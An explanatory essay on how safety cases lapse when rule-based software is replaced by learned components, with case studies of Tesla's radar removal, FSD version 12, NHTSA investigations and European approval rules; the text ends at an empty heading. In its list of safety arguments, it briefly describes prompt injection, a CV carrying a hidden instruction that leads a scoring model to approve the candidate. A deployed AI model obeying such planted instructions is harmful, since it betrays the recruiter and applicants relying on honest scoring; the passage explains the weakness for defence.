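# Replacing rule-based software with learned components: which safety arguments stop holding

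## What a safety case is and how a change can undo it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company that builds or runs a railway, a reactor or a weapon writes one before the system goes into service, typically for a regulator. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation takes a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and they must keep monitoring and reporting its performance once it is on the road.

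Systems change after someone has written the safety case, and software changes more often than most things. Rule-based software follows instructions, tables or thresholds that people wrote explicitly. A learned component gets its behaviour from training a model on data. Many safety arguments about software hold only because people wrote the behaviour down and other people can read it. When engineers replace a rule-based component with a learned one, or retrain a learned one, some of those arguments stop being true while the documents and tests that depend on them stay unchanged. This is a silent lapse, because nothing has failed yet to alert anyone.

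### The four parts

Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* divides a safety case into requirements, evidence, argument and context. The requirements are the safety objectives. The evidence comes from tests, analysis and study of the system. The argument shows how the evidence meets the requirements, and the context is the assumptions and definitions the argument relies on.

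Their example is a control system that has to be safe. The argument claims that the engineers have dealt with every hazard they identified, and that they developed the software with a rigour that suits those hazards. Narrower claims support the first of these. One is that a particular hazard cannot occur, which is supported by a mathematical proof about the program. Another is that a different hazard has a probability below one in a million per year, which is supported by a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure rates of individual parts into a failure rate for the whole. The context includes the list of hazards and the tolerable level of risk, without which "dealt with every hazard" has no definite meaning.

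Kelly and McDermid draw a safety case as boxes and arrows, using Goal Structuring Notation, so that an engineer can follow the arrows to see what depends on what. In a case written as ordinary prose, the dependencies are hard to find, and the writers often didn't record their assumptions.

### Maintaining a case after a change

Change impact analysis identifies which claims and evidence in a safety case a change affects, and what the engineers must redo. Kelly and McDermid's procedure for it has five steps, the first three to assess the damage and the last two to repair it.

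Maintaining a safety case begins with recognising a challenge to it, which can be hard. British trains had a buzzer that sounded when a driver passed a signal at danger, and the safety argument assumed that drivers would react to it. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption becomes false even though the equipment hasn't changed. Other challenges are easier to spot, such as a new regulation after an accident, a plan to run a reactor past its intended life, or failure data that contradict an estimate.

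In the second step, the engineer puts a cross on the item in the diagram that the change calls into question. In the third, the engineer traces how doubt spreads from that item. If it is a piece of evidence, doubt spreads upward to each claim it supports, and then to the claims above. If it is an item of context, doubt also spreads downward, because every claim underneath inherits that context. The rules are deliberately pessimistic, so they produce a list of everything the change might affect, and the engineer then strikes out the items where it does no harm. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reason for each deletion, since a wrong "no impact" decision is one way to miss the consequences of a change.

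The engineer then decides what to repair, considering whether the requirement could be weaker, whether the operators could restrict the conditions of use, and whether new evidence could fill the gap. Finally, the engineer restates the damaged claims from the top down until evidence supports them again. A repair is itself a change, so it goes through the same steps.

Consider how the procedure applies to a reactor's trip system, which shuts the reactor down and must respond in less than 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing was 2.4 seconds. Later the engineers find a flaw in the analysis tool, so they put a cross on the analysis results. The 2.7-second claim is now in doubt, and so is the claim that the system meets the 5-second requirement. The tests still support the second claim with room to spare, so the safety case is weaker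 but still stands. The sensible repair is to rerun the analysis on a corrected tool, check that the assumed instruction times still hold, and restate the worst-case claim if the new figure is, say, 2.9 seconds.

Both figures in that example depend on the claim that the design is simple enough for engineers to find an upper limit on its response time. A neural network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic on every input, so this claim might still hold after a switch to a learned component. Claims about what the component will output are less likely to hold.

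Changing one part of a car can affect safety claims about a part that nobody changed. *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a powered sliding door that must not move when the car is travelling faster than 15 km/h. A controller checks the speed, and a redundant switch separately cuts the power to the door above that speed. If the manufacturer removes the switch, claims that mention it need new wording. A claim about the controller can keep its wording, but engineers have to check again whether it is true. Kokaly and colleagues cite a study in which engineers spent an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on this kind of work. Tools can trace some of the effects of a change, for instance by flagging evidence that came from an old version of a design, as Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) proposed in *An Approach to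 Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*.

### A braking rule and a braking network

A car's emergency braking software might follow a simple rule that divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed and brakes if the result is below 1.5 seconds. At 20 m and 15 m/s, the result is 1.33 seconds, so the car brakes. At 19 m and the same speed, it is 1.27 seconds, so the car also brakes. Engineers can know this without a test because, at a fixed speed, the result falls as the distance falls. At 15 m/s, the car therefore brakes at every distance below 22.5 m (1.5 × 15).

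Test plans rely on this. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) describes how testers usually group similar inputs into classes, assume that one test per class is enough to catch a fault there, and add tests on either side of each boundary between classes. For the braking rule at 15 m/s, a test at 22.4 m (brake) and another at 22.6 m (don't brake) would, together with the formula, cover every distance.

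Now the manufacturer replaces the rule with a network that takes the same two numbers and has learned from recorded driving when to brake. It passes tests at 22.4 m, 22.6 m and 20 m. These results don't prove that it will brake at 19 m. It probably will, but the reason for expecting it to has changed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a set of training examples, which is always incomplete, replaces the written specification, and that safety depends on assuming the component behaves smoothly between those examples. The network also contains no explicit boundary at 22.5 m. Training may have put the boundary somewhere else, or left a small range around 19 m where the car fails to brake, and a tester following the old plan has no reason to check there.

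*Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* (2020) raises a related problem with training software. In classic boundary testing, testers assume that a loop that works for zero, one and the maximum number of rounds also works for every number in between. But an algorithm that fits a curve to data can break because of the shape of the data, which no choice of end points captures.

The test file has not changed, and every test still passes. Those passes used to support a claim about all distances, but now that a network has replaced the rule, they support a claim about only the three tested. Engineers can run many more tests and estimate an error rate, and the National Academies conclude that for large vision networks verification has to fall back on testing. But a safety case that relied on the software being unable to fail in a given way has to be rewritten around the weaker claim that such failures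 are rare.

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested smoothness in leading image models of the time by imitating a slight turn of the camera that moved an image by one pixel. The shift significantly changed the model's internal representation for about 40% of test images. They also found a method that cut the share of images on which such a shift could fool a model to less than 5%, but lowered accuracy by 1%. These were general image models, not braking systems, so the percentages don't carry over to a car, but they suggest that smoothness needs its own evidence.

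Designers can also build part of the old guarantee back in. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes networks with no negative weights, whose nodes never lower their output when their input rises. The network's output therefore cannot fall when any input rises. If the inputs are the closing speed and the negative of the distance, and the car brakes when the output passes a threshold, then braking at 20 m once more implies braking at 19 m. The simplest networks of this type can represent only a limited range of functions. The paper offers a more flexible design, but for learning mathematical safety certificates, not for driving. The method also needs inputs with a natural order, such as distance and speed. Camera pixels lack this order, because no single pixel gets steadily brighter as a pedestrian gets closer.

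### Six kinds of argument

The braking formula is an example of an argument that depends on how a component works internally or how it has performed in the past. Six kinds of such arguments matter for the cases in later sections.

1. Tracing each requirement to code. An assessor takes a requirement and finds the lines that carry it out. This can lapse because a trained model has no such lines. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, found that trained models lack both a requirements specification and a design specification. The three, who work for the car-parts maker DENSO, suggest using carefully specified test data and training data in place of the two documents.
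2. Stated bounds on output. A line of code caps the steering angle, and other parts rely on the cap. The argument lapses if the cap disappears along with the old code and nobody puts a separate limiter behind the model.
3. Independence between two channels. Two components do the same job, and the case counts on their not failing together. If both now learn from the same data, one odd input can defeat both.
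4. The operating record, meaning evidence from past use such as miles driven or demands handled without failure. The record belongs to the version that earned it, and how much of it a successor can inherit is a statistical question.
5. Assumptions that other parts and people make about the component. Engineers may have tuned a filter to the old component's typical errors, and a driver may have learned when to take over. These assumptions can lapse unnoticed because often nobody wrote them down.
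6. Separation of data from commands. A well-built program can store a stranger's text without ever executing it, but a language model receives its instructions and the stranger's text as one stream.

The sixth kind comes from computer security. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it. For decades attackers typed database commands into web forms and got databases to run them. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the user's text as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model may follow it. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and has more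 confidence in conventional safeguards that limit what the whole system can do.

Safety arguments of these kinds were failing unnoticed long before machine learning. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its guidance units ran software nearly identical to Ariane 4's. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the conversion of a value related to horizontal velocity, which had grown too large for the 16 bits allotted to it. Engineers had left the conversion unprotected because they reasoned that the value had a physical limit or a large safety margin. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The assumed bound, the claim that the units would fail independently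 and the software's good operating record were therefore no longer valid evidence of safety, even though the code had hardly changed.

### Changing anything changes everything

Tracing a change saves work only if an engineer can identify claims that the change does not affect. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued from experience at Google that engineers lose this ability with learned components. They called the principle "changing anything changes everything".

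Training sets all of a model's weights together to fit the data, so if the typical values of one input shift, the best weight for every other input may shift too. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, and so can changing the selection of training examples, a learning setting, or the rule for when to stop training.

To make a car with a rule-based component more cautious around lorries, an engineer edits the lorry threshold, and a reviewer can see that the line for cyclists hasn't changed. With a learned component, the engineer adds pictures of lorries and retrains the model. This also changes the weights that help it recognise cyclists, because many of the same weights are used for both. Plenty of retraining does little harm, and cyclists may even be better off, but nobody can tell by comparing the old and new weights. An impact analysis should therefore mark every claim about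 the model's behaviour for checking again.

Improving one model can also harm the system as a whole. When several models vote, the group does well partly because its members make different mistakes. Sculley and colleagues point out that a better member can make the group worse if its remaining mistakes coincide with those of the others. Similarly, if a second model has learned to allow for a small, long-standing error in the first, correcting the first makes the second go wrong. The owners of the first model may not know that the second exists, since other teams often use a model's output without telling anyone. Teams can restrict access to the output, measure results separately for each type of case, and keep a frozen copy of the old version until someone has fully vetted the new one. These remedies are sensible, but each has drawbacks. A frozen copy, for example, goes out of date and has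 to be maintained.

### Replacement and in-place update

Replacing rules with a model damages a safety case by changing the form of the component. The lines of code that implemented a requirement are gone, and a cap on the output or the barrier between data and commands may be gone too. Such a replacement is usually a project with a budget and a date, so people expect to revise the safety case, but they can miss the parts that relied on the software without mentioning it.

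An in-place update puts a new version of a model behind the same name or interface in a system already in use, so the rest of the system connects to it as before. Such updates can happen every few weeks. The safety case keeps the same form, but if it was sound to begin with, it relied on test results, the operating record and assumptions built into neighbouring parts, and an update makes all of these out of date. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, lists fine-tuning and model replacement among the changes that can end a safety claim "without an obvious failure". It calls for an impact analysis of every safety-relevant change and warns against releasing an update merely because the average score went up.

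Suppose an old version makes 100 errors on 10,000 test cases and the new one makes 80. If 50 of the 80 are old errors, the other 30 are regressions, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The new version makes fewer errors overall, but in those 30 cases a driver or a neighbouring component has come to rely on the system and no longer should.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that developers justify each update by comparison, using regression tests and dated evidence to show that the new version is as safe as the last. This is less work than starting again and probably the only workable way to keep up with frequent releases, but it makes each version's case depend on the one before. If the first case had already lapsed, every later version could be at least as safe as its predecessor without any of them being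 acceptably safe.

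## Tesla's removal of radar, 2021 to 2026

In May 2021 Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without the forward-facing radar used in its earlier cars. Tesla Vision, a system of eight cameras and a neural network, took over estimating the distance and speed of other vehicles. Cruise control, emergency braking and the driver-assistance package Autopilot all rely on those estimates, as does Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more ambitious package that still needs a driver to supervise it. Chief executive Elon Musk had called radar one of the last "crutches" Tesla wanted to remove, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). The change affected what the car perceives, and Tesla replaced its hand-written driving rules only later.

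### From measuring distance to estimating it

A radar sends out radio waves and measures distance by timing the echo, which takes a third of a microsecond to return from a car 50 m ahead. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the closing speed. Both measurements work on unfamiliar types of vehicle, and fog or low sun barely affects them. But a car radar is poor at telling precisely which direction an echo came from, so a bridge over the road can produce much the same signal as a stopped car. A bridge is easy to recognise in a camera image, but the image doesn't record distance, and glare, fog or dust can make it unusable.

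When the camera and radar disagree, software has to decide what to do. Suppose each misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will miss 0.01% of obstacles, but it will brake in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both report one, it will miss about 2% of obstacles and brake in 0.01% of empty scenes.

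It is unclear how much of Tesla's method for combining camera and radar data was hand-written. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), which covers a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's self-driving work, mentions a "legacy network" that worked with the radar. Part of the old system was already learned, and accounts of the talk give no breakdown of the rest. The radar removal is therefore only partly a case of learned software replacing rules. More clearly, it replaced a physical measurement with a learned estimate.

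IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* describes two ways to get distance from cameras. One is to triangulate from the views of two cameras set well apart. The other is to train a network on huge numbers of images to recognize cues to depth. Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell, thought Tesla probably used the second, because its front cameras are too close together for the first. Leaf Jiang, whose company sells triangulating camera systems, pointed out that a network can confuse an adult at 50 m with a child at 25 m. A 1.8 m adult at 50 m and a 0.9 m child at 25 m fill the same height in the picture (1.8/50 and 0.9/25 are both 0.036), so the network has to tell them apart by shape, shading or position on the road.

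A single image also doesn't show how fast objects are moving. Tesla's network therefore merges the eight camera views, then merges successive frames, and outputs a distance, velocity and acceleration for each object.

### Tesla's case for the change

Karpathy gave the talk in June 2021 at a workshop of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Tesla had collected a million ten-second clips from customers' cars. Large networks, too slow to run in a car, labelled the distance and speed of objects in each clip. The engineers then used radar readings and human reviewers to correct the labels. Because the labelling happened after the drive, the networks could use later frames to locate vehicles in earlier ones.

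Tesla trained the car's own network on those labels and ran it in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it made predictions without controlling anything. According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21*, engineers had written 221 triggers to pick out moments worth studying, such as a tunnel entrance or a disagreement between camera and radar. They corrected the errors, added similar examples, retrained the network and sent it out again, seven times in all. Radar therefore helped train and check the network that replaced it. Cars without radar can't report disagreements between camera and radar, so this check weakens as they make up more of the fleet, unless Tesla keeps enough test cars with radar.

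*Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on the talk, lists three situations in which the new network did better than the old combination:

- When the car ahead braked hard, the radar lost track of it and picked it up again several times.
- At bridges, the old system slowed for no reason.
- With a stationary vehicle ahead, the old system responded at 110 m and the new one at 180 m. At 30 m/s (67 mph), that is 2.3 seconds more warning.

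Karpathy concluded that vision had become a hundred times better than radar, which was "starting to contribute noise".

These are real gains, but all three examples come from situations where radar is weak. Karpathy also showed tracking that continued through dust and snow clouds, which would be stronger evidence that cameras suffice. According to the notes, though, the dust example came from offline labelling, which can use frames from after the cloud to join up a vehicle's track. A car doesn't have those later frames while it is driving.

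The new system had also driven too few miles to show that it was safer than the old one. The notes list a crash rate of one per 5 million miles for the old system and no rate yet for the new one, which had covered 15 million miles, 1.7 million of them on Autopilot. Even if none of those 1.7 million miles ended in a crash, a system as dangerous as the old one would have had about a 71% chance of the same result (it would average 0.34 crashes over that distance, and e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71).

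### Ratings withdrawn and restored

After Tesla told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, about the change, the agency stopped listing four features for cars built from April 27, 2021: forward collision warning, lane departure warning, automatic braking before a crash, and a system that adds force when a driver brakes too gently. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded testing body, moved to withdraw its Top Safety Pick+ award only from cars without radar, and the magazine Consumer Reports withdrew its Top Pick (Krisher, *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models*, 2021).

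Tesla said on its website, as quoted by Teslarati, that the features were working and only awaited "confirmatory testing". But it had also warned that some features might be "limited or inactive" at delivery. Consumer Reports asked Tesla whether any cars had been delivered without working collision warning or emergency braking, but Tesla didn't answer (*Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award*).

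IIHS tested a Model 3 without radar in June 2021. IIHS and Consumer Reports both restored their awards to the car on June 29, the date of Loveday's report, *Tesla Model 3 Once Again CR Top Pick* (2021). By then NHTSA had restored credit only for lane departure warning. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the Model Y received its IIHS award in December. It later passed NHTSA's tests for all four features.

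In June the car without radar scored the same as the car with it. A software update then raised the camera-only car's pedestrian rating to the top grade. IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model 3* reports that when a child-sized dummy crossed the road, the radar car slowed by only 3 mph in the 12 mph test and 5 mph in the 25 mph test, while the updated camera-only car avoided the dummy both times. Since the camera-only car had scored no better than the radar car before the update, the improvement probably came from the new software and not from removing radar.

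The episode was a public change impact analysis. Outside bodies withdrew evidence that depended on the radar after Tesla removed it, and reinstated that evidence after a new test. This worked because Tesla reported the hardware change. Software changes are harder for outsiders to detect. Consumer Reports recalls that some Tesla owners lost automatic emergency braking for more than a day after an update in 2018. In July 2021, the update to version 9 of FSD stopped using radar input in that mode, even in cars that had radar.

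The new tests also left out fog, dust and glare, conditions in which radar had been the better sensor. IIHS ran its vehicle tests at 12 and 25 mph and its pedestrian tests by day, at up to 37 mph. The restored ratings are good evidence that the cars brake well in clear conditions, but they don't show how the cars perform when the cameras' view is poor.

### Unexpected braking

In November 2021 drivers began to complain that their cars slowed suddenly on open roads with cruise control, Autopilot or FSD switched on. NHTSA had 99 such complaints by the end of the year and 314 by February 16, 2022. It then opened an investigation, PE22002, covering 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the car in a typical complaint lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override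 the braking. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road.

The role of shadows suggests a problem with the cameras, because radar doesn't detect shadows. The timing also partly fits. NHTSA found "some behavior that aligned with" the switch to cameras in Tesla's complaint and field data. But complaints also clustered around a recall, the opening of the investigation and the press coverage, so publicity may explain some of the rise.

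Karpathy had presented fewer false slowdowns as a benefit of dropping radar. The cameras may have ended the slowdowns at bridges but introduced others at shadows. NHTSA's closing document gives no rate of false braking for the older radar cars, so it doesn't show whether false braking increased or decreased overall.

Tesla released two firmware updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency found no crashes in its own 1,182 incident reports or in the 25,731 it counted from Tesla. On June 29, 2026, it closed the case without requiring anything of Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

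The fall in complaints is good news for drivers but weaker evidence that perception improved. A manufacturer can reduce false braking by requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle before the car slows, but the car may then miss more real obstacles. NHTSA raised this possibility in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter for its second investigation, when it asked Tesla how each update since April 2023 had affected false braking in poor visibility and what trade-offs Tesla had observed.

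### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla seems to have recognised in 2021 that dropping radar left a gap. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), as Tesla moved to cameras it developed software to detect when their view had become too poor, and sent it to new and existing cars. In a safety case, this software would count as a repair for the gap, but it is still unclear whether it works.

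NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's driver assistance (PE24031) on October 17, 2024, prompted by four crashes that Tesla had reported under a standing order on crashes involving such systems. By March 18, 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). Another NHTSA document on the case puts the number of cars covered at about 3.2 million.

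In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes of this kind. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA's concern therefore covers the software "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency is examining six more incidents.

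Nine crashes is a small number for 3.2 million cars, but calculating a crash rate requires knowing how far FSD has driven in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents aren't public, but Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) guesses from the title that it analyzes situations that radar catches and cameras miss. Another request asks for any validation Tesla did in poor visibility, before or after the 2021 change. American carmakers certify their own cars, so Tesla didn't need approval to remove the radar, and the agency was asking for this evidence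 five years later.

### One kind of sensor and a warning

When Tesla removed radar, it lost the safety argument based on independent sensors. Radar and cameras fail under different conditions, so one could often cover for the other. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich, who has worked on camera-based driving, told IEEE Spectrum that three different sensors are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Tesla has replaced the second sensor with software that judges whether the camera images are good enough.

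That software is also a learned component. NHTSA's questions about two versions of it, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", concern their training data and the thresholds at which they trigger. It is therefore hard to treat the software's errors as independent of the errors it is meant to catch. Suppose the cameras miss a vehicle in 1 of every 1,000 foggy approaches, and the software flags 99% of poor images. That gives one unflagged miss in 100,000 approaches, but only if the software does as well on images where the main network misses a vehicle as on other poor images. Both use the same images, and a kind of dust that is rare in Tesla's data may be rare in the training of both. If the software flags only half of the images where the main network misses a vehicle, the figure becomes 1 in 2,000. Tesla would therefore need to report how well the software does on scenes where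 FSD missed something, because a good overall score would not be enough.

A warning is also a weaker safeguard than a second measurement. The car can brake using a distance measured by radar, whereas a driver who gets an alert needs time to look up and react. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any study of how the changes affect drivers.

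Musk defended the removal in a post quoted in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*, arguing that a second sensor has to add enough information to justify the complexity of integrating it. In messages to Electrek's editor, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made the car less safe. Electrek disputes the claim that no suitable radar existed. Tesla engineers reportedly disagreed with Musk too, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

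The defence is partly convincing. A car that brakes for every stationary radar echo will brake at bridges, and one that ignores these echoes relies on its cameras to detect stopped vehicles, so radar adds little in detecting them. Krisher noted that before the change, Teslas on Autopilot had struck parked police cars and fire engines, and at least three people had died when their cars ran under trailers or into a highway barrier. The 180 m response to a stationary vehicle improves on this weakness. Together with the IIHS results and the absence of crashes in the braking investigation, this is reasonable evidence that the camera-only cars are at least as safe in clear conditions.

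Nothing comparable is public for poor visibility. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists "Multimodal sensors are indispensable" first, but Waymo's cars have no driver to warn, so they need the second sensor more. Radar might not have prevented the nine crashes. It would probably have tracked a moving vehicle ahead through the glare or dust, but the old software might have discounted the echo from a stationary one.

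Tesla could have compared the new network with radar in fog and low sun in 2021, when it was running the network in shadow mode in cars that still had radar. Its answers to NHTSA on validation and on "Radar Saves Us" were originally due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those and six other answers to September 23.

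## Tesla's learned driving software and the Dutch approval

After removing radar, which changed how its cars perceive the road, Tesla changed how they decide what to do with version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024. In earlier versions, neural networks located lanes, vehicles and signs, and hand-written code mostly chose the path and speed. In its release notes for version 12, Tesla said it had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ with a single network for city driving, trained on millions of video clips. It moved motorway driving to the same approach in late 2024.

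The figure of 300,000 lines is Tesla's own, and outsiders can't check it because the code isn't public. It also doesn't show how much code stayed, though some clearly did. *Article 39*, Tesla's published case for European approval, describes a neural network "at the core" of FSD and several mechanisms around it. A driver-monitoring system gives escalating warnings, then stops the car if the driver doesn't respond. A setting controls how far the car may exceed the speed limit. Automatic emergency braking also works when a person is driving. Engineers can still read and change settings like these, but they lost the readable code for choosing a path and speed, which used to contain most of the traffic rules.

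### Stop signs before and after version 12

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars (recall 22V-037) because FSD could roll through all-way stops, junctions with a stop sign on every approach, at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's engineers had written this behaviour deliberately. The car rolled only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. US traffic law requires a full stop, so Tesla switched the function off with an update.

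After the recall, the safety argument was that a particular function had made the car roll through stop signs, and that function was now disabled. An engineer could confirm this by finding the function's switch and every place in the code that used that switch.

Even then, the argument covered only one cause of rolling stops. The car still had to detect the sign, and other code could also make it roll through. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars (recall 23V-085) because FSD could still enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely, among other faults.

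In version 12, the claim that the function is disabled may still be true, since the old code is gone or unused, but it no longer has any bearing on whether the car rolls through stop signs. The network learned by imitating human drivers, many of whom do this, so it could pick up the habit without anyone programming it. The change would not reopen the recall that Tesla had completed two years earlier.

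Tesla can remove rolling stops from the training clips or penalise the network for them, but engineers then have to test whether this worked. A coded check that prevents the car from proceeding until its speed reaches zero would restore more of the assurance that rule-based software gave, although it would still depend on the car detecting the stop sign.

The replacement evidence is a success rate. Between June and November 2025, Tesla's trained drivers tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities. The car passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 93%. In the other 191, the driver intervened to keep the car safe or legal. Tesla classed none of these failures as safety-critical. It had chosen difficult routes, so the success rate on ordinary roads may be higher. Some of the failures may also have had nothing to do with rolling through the stop sign.

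The 93% is less precise than it looks because Tesla's 95% confidence interval, 91.9% to 93.9%, treats the tests as independent. Tesla's drivers covered the six routes 611 times, so they passed the same signs repeatedly. A network that mishandles a particular sign will probably do so on many passes, so its success rate on new signs could easily fall outside that interval. In one group of daytime drives, apparently from a single city, the car passed 88% of the stop-sign tests, and in another it passed 98.6%. The scoring also depends on the driver stepping in, so a slow roll that the driver allowed could count as a pass.

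### The US investigation of traffic violations

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD, such as running red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. It later counted 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens* (Ashraf, 2026). Because of the volume of data, Tesla asked for more time to answer two of the agency's requests, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those to April 13, 2026. The case was still open in June, when the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, cited it in a letter to transport ministers.

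The reports don't show that the learned planner caused the violations. The 2023 recall covered similar faults in the older software, including careless driving through yellow lights. According to Tesla, North American cars with its latest hardware also drove about 4.5 times as many miles on FSD in 2025 as in 2024, so reports would probably have risen even if the software had stayed equally safe. To isolate the effect of the design, NHTSA would need to compare violations per mile for the old and new software on similar roads.

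The design does affect how anyone could confirm a remedy. In 2022 Tesla could disable a function and point to the change. If NHTSA now finds a defect in how FSD treats red lights, and Tesla responds by retraining the network, the evidence for the repair will be another set of test results. In the European route tests, drivers intervened at 846 of 34,024 traffic lights, about one in 40. Tesla again classed none of these failures as safety-critical. If a later version failed at one in 80, NHTSA would have to decide whether that rate was good enough, which it did not have to do when Tesla switched a function off.

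### What the law requires when software changes

Under American self-certification, Tesla didn't need permission to remove the radar or replace its planner, and it doesn't need permission for each update. If it learns of a safety defect, it has to report it and recall the cars, often by sending them new software. The law doesn't require a safety case for the old version or an analysis of which safety arguments the new version affects.

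In Europe an authority has to approve a type of vehicle or vehicle system before anyone can sell it. Two UN regulations then apply to a system like FSD:

- UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must have an audited process for managing them, and must determine and record whether each update affects an approved system or adds or alters a function. If the update affects what the authority approved, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority before releasing it. An identification number ties the approved software to its approval.
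- UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance. It limits what the system may do, sets requirements for monitoring the driver, and makes the manufacturer report on the system's performance in use.

Regulation 156 requires change impact analysis, but the manufacturer does the first analysis. For hand-written code, the manufacturer can support a finding of "no effect" by comparing the two versions line by line. Comparing the old and new weights of a retrained planner can't support that finding, for the reasons Sculley and colleagues gave.

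Regulation 171 is a poor fit for a learned planner. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) explains the problem from the perspective of the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into the commands that move the car. Such a model sometimes "cannot practically be bound by specific limits", and traditional tests, which assume repeatable results, suit it poorly.

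Article 39 of the EU type-approval regulation lets a manufacturer seek an exemption for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the incompatibility, describe how the system provides at least as much safety as the waived rules would, and present test results that prove it. A European Commission guideline allows one member state to grant a provisional approval, valid only on its own territory, if it informs the others. The other states can recognise the approval or wait for an EU-wide vote.

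Tesla asked for five exemptions:

1. On motorways, FSD may start manoeuvres itself without asking the driver to hold the wheel, provided it can monitor the driver visually.
2. It may do the same on other roads.
3. It may start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver to pay attention.
4. It may corner harder than the regulation allows.
5. It may sometimes exceed the speed limit it has detected, to keep up with traffic.

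Tesla's general explanation for the exemptions is that its network plans by "continuous probabilistic optimization" and so can't fit rules written for deterministic software. This is more convincing for the limit on cornering, which restricts the network's output, than for the requirement that drivers hold the wheel, since a car can prompt them to do that whatever kind of software is steering. A separate limiter could enforce the cornering limit, but it might interrupt a safe turn.

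The cornering exemption also shows how the safety argument changes. A fixed limit supports the claim that the car will not exceed it. Tesla instead compares FSD with people driving Teslas by hand, and FSD reaches sideways accelerations of 3 m/s² or more 55% to 75% less often. That may well be safer overall, but anyone whose analysis relied on the limit, such as an engineer estimating how well a driver can take over in a bend, now has to allow for harder cornering.

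### RDW's evidence

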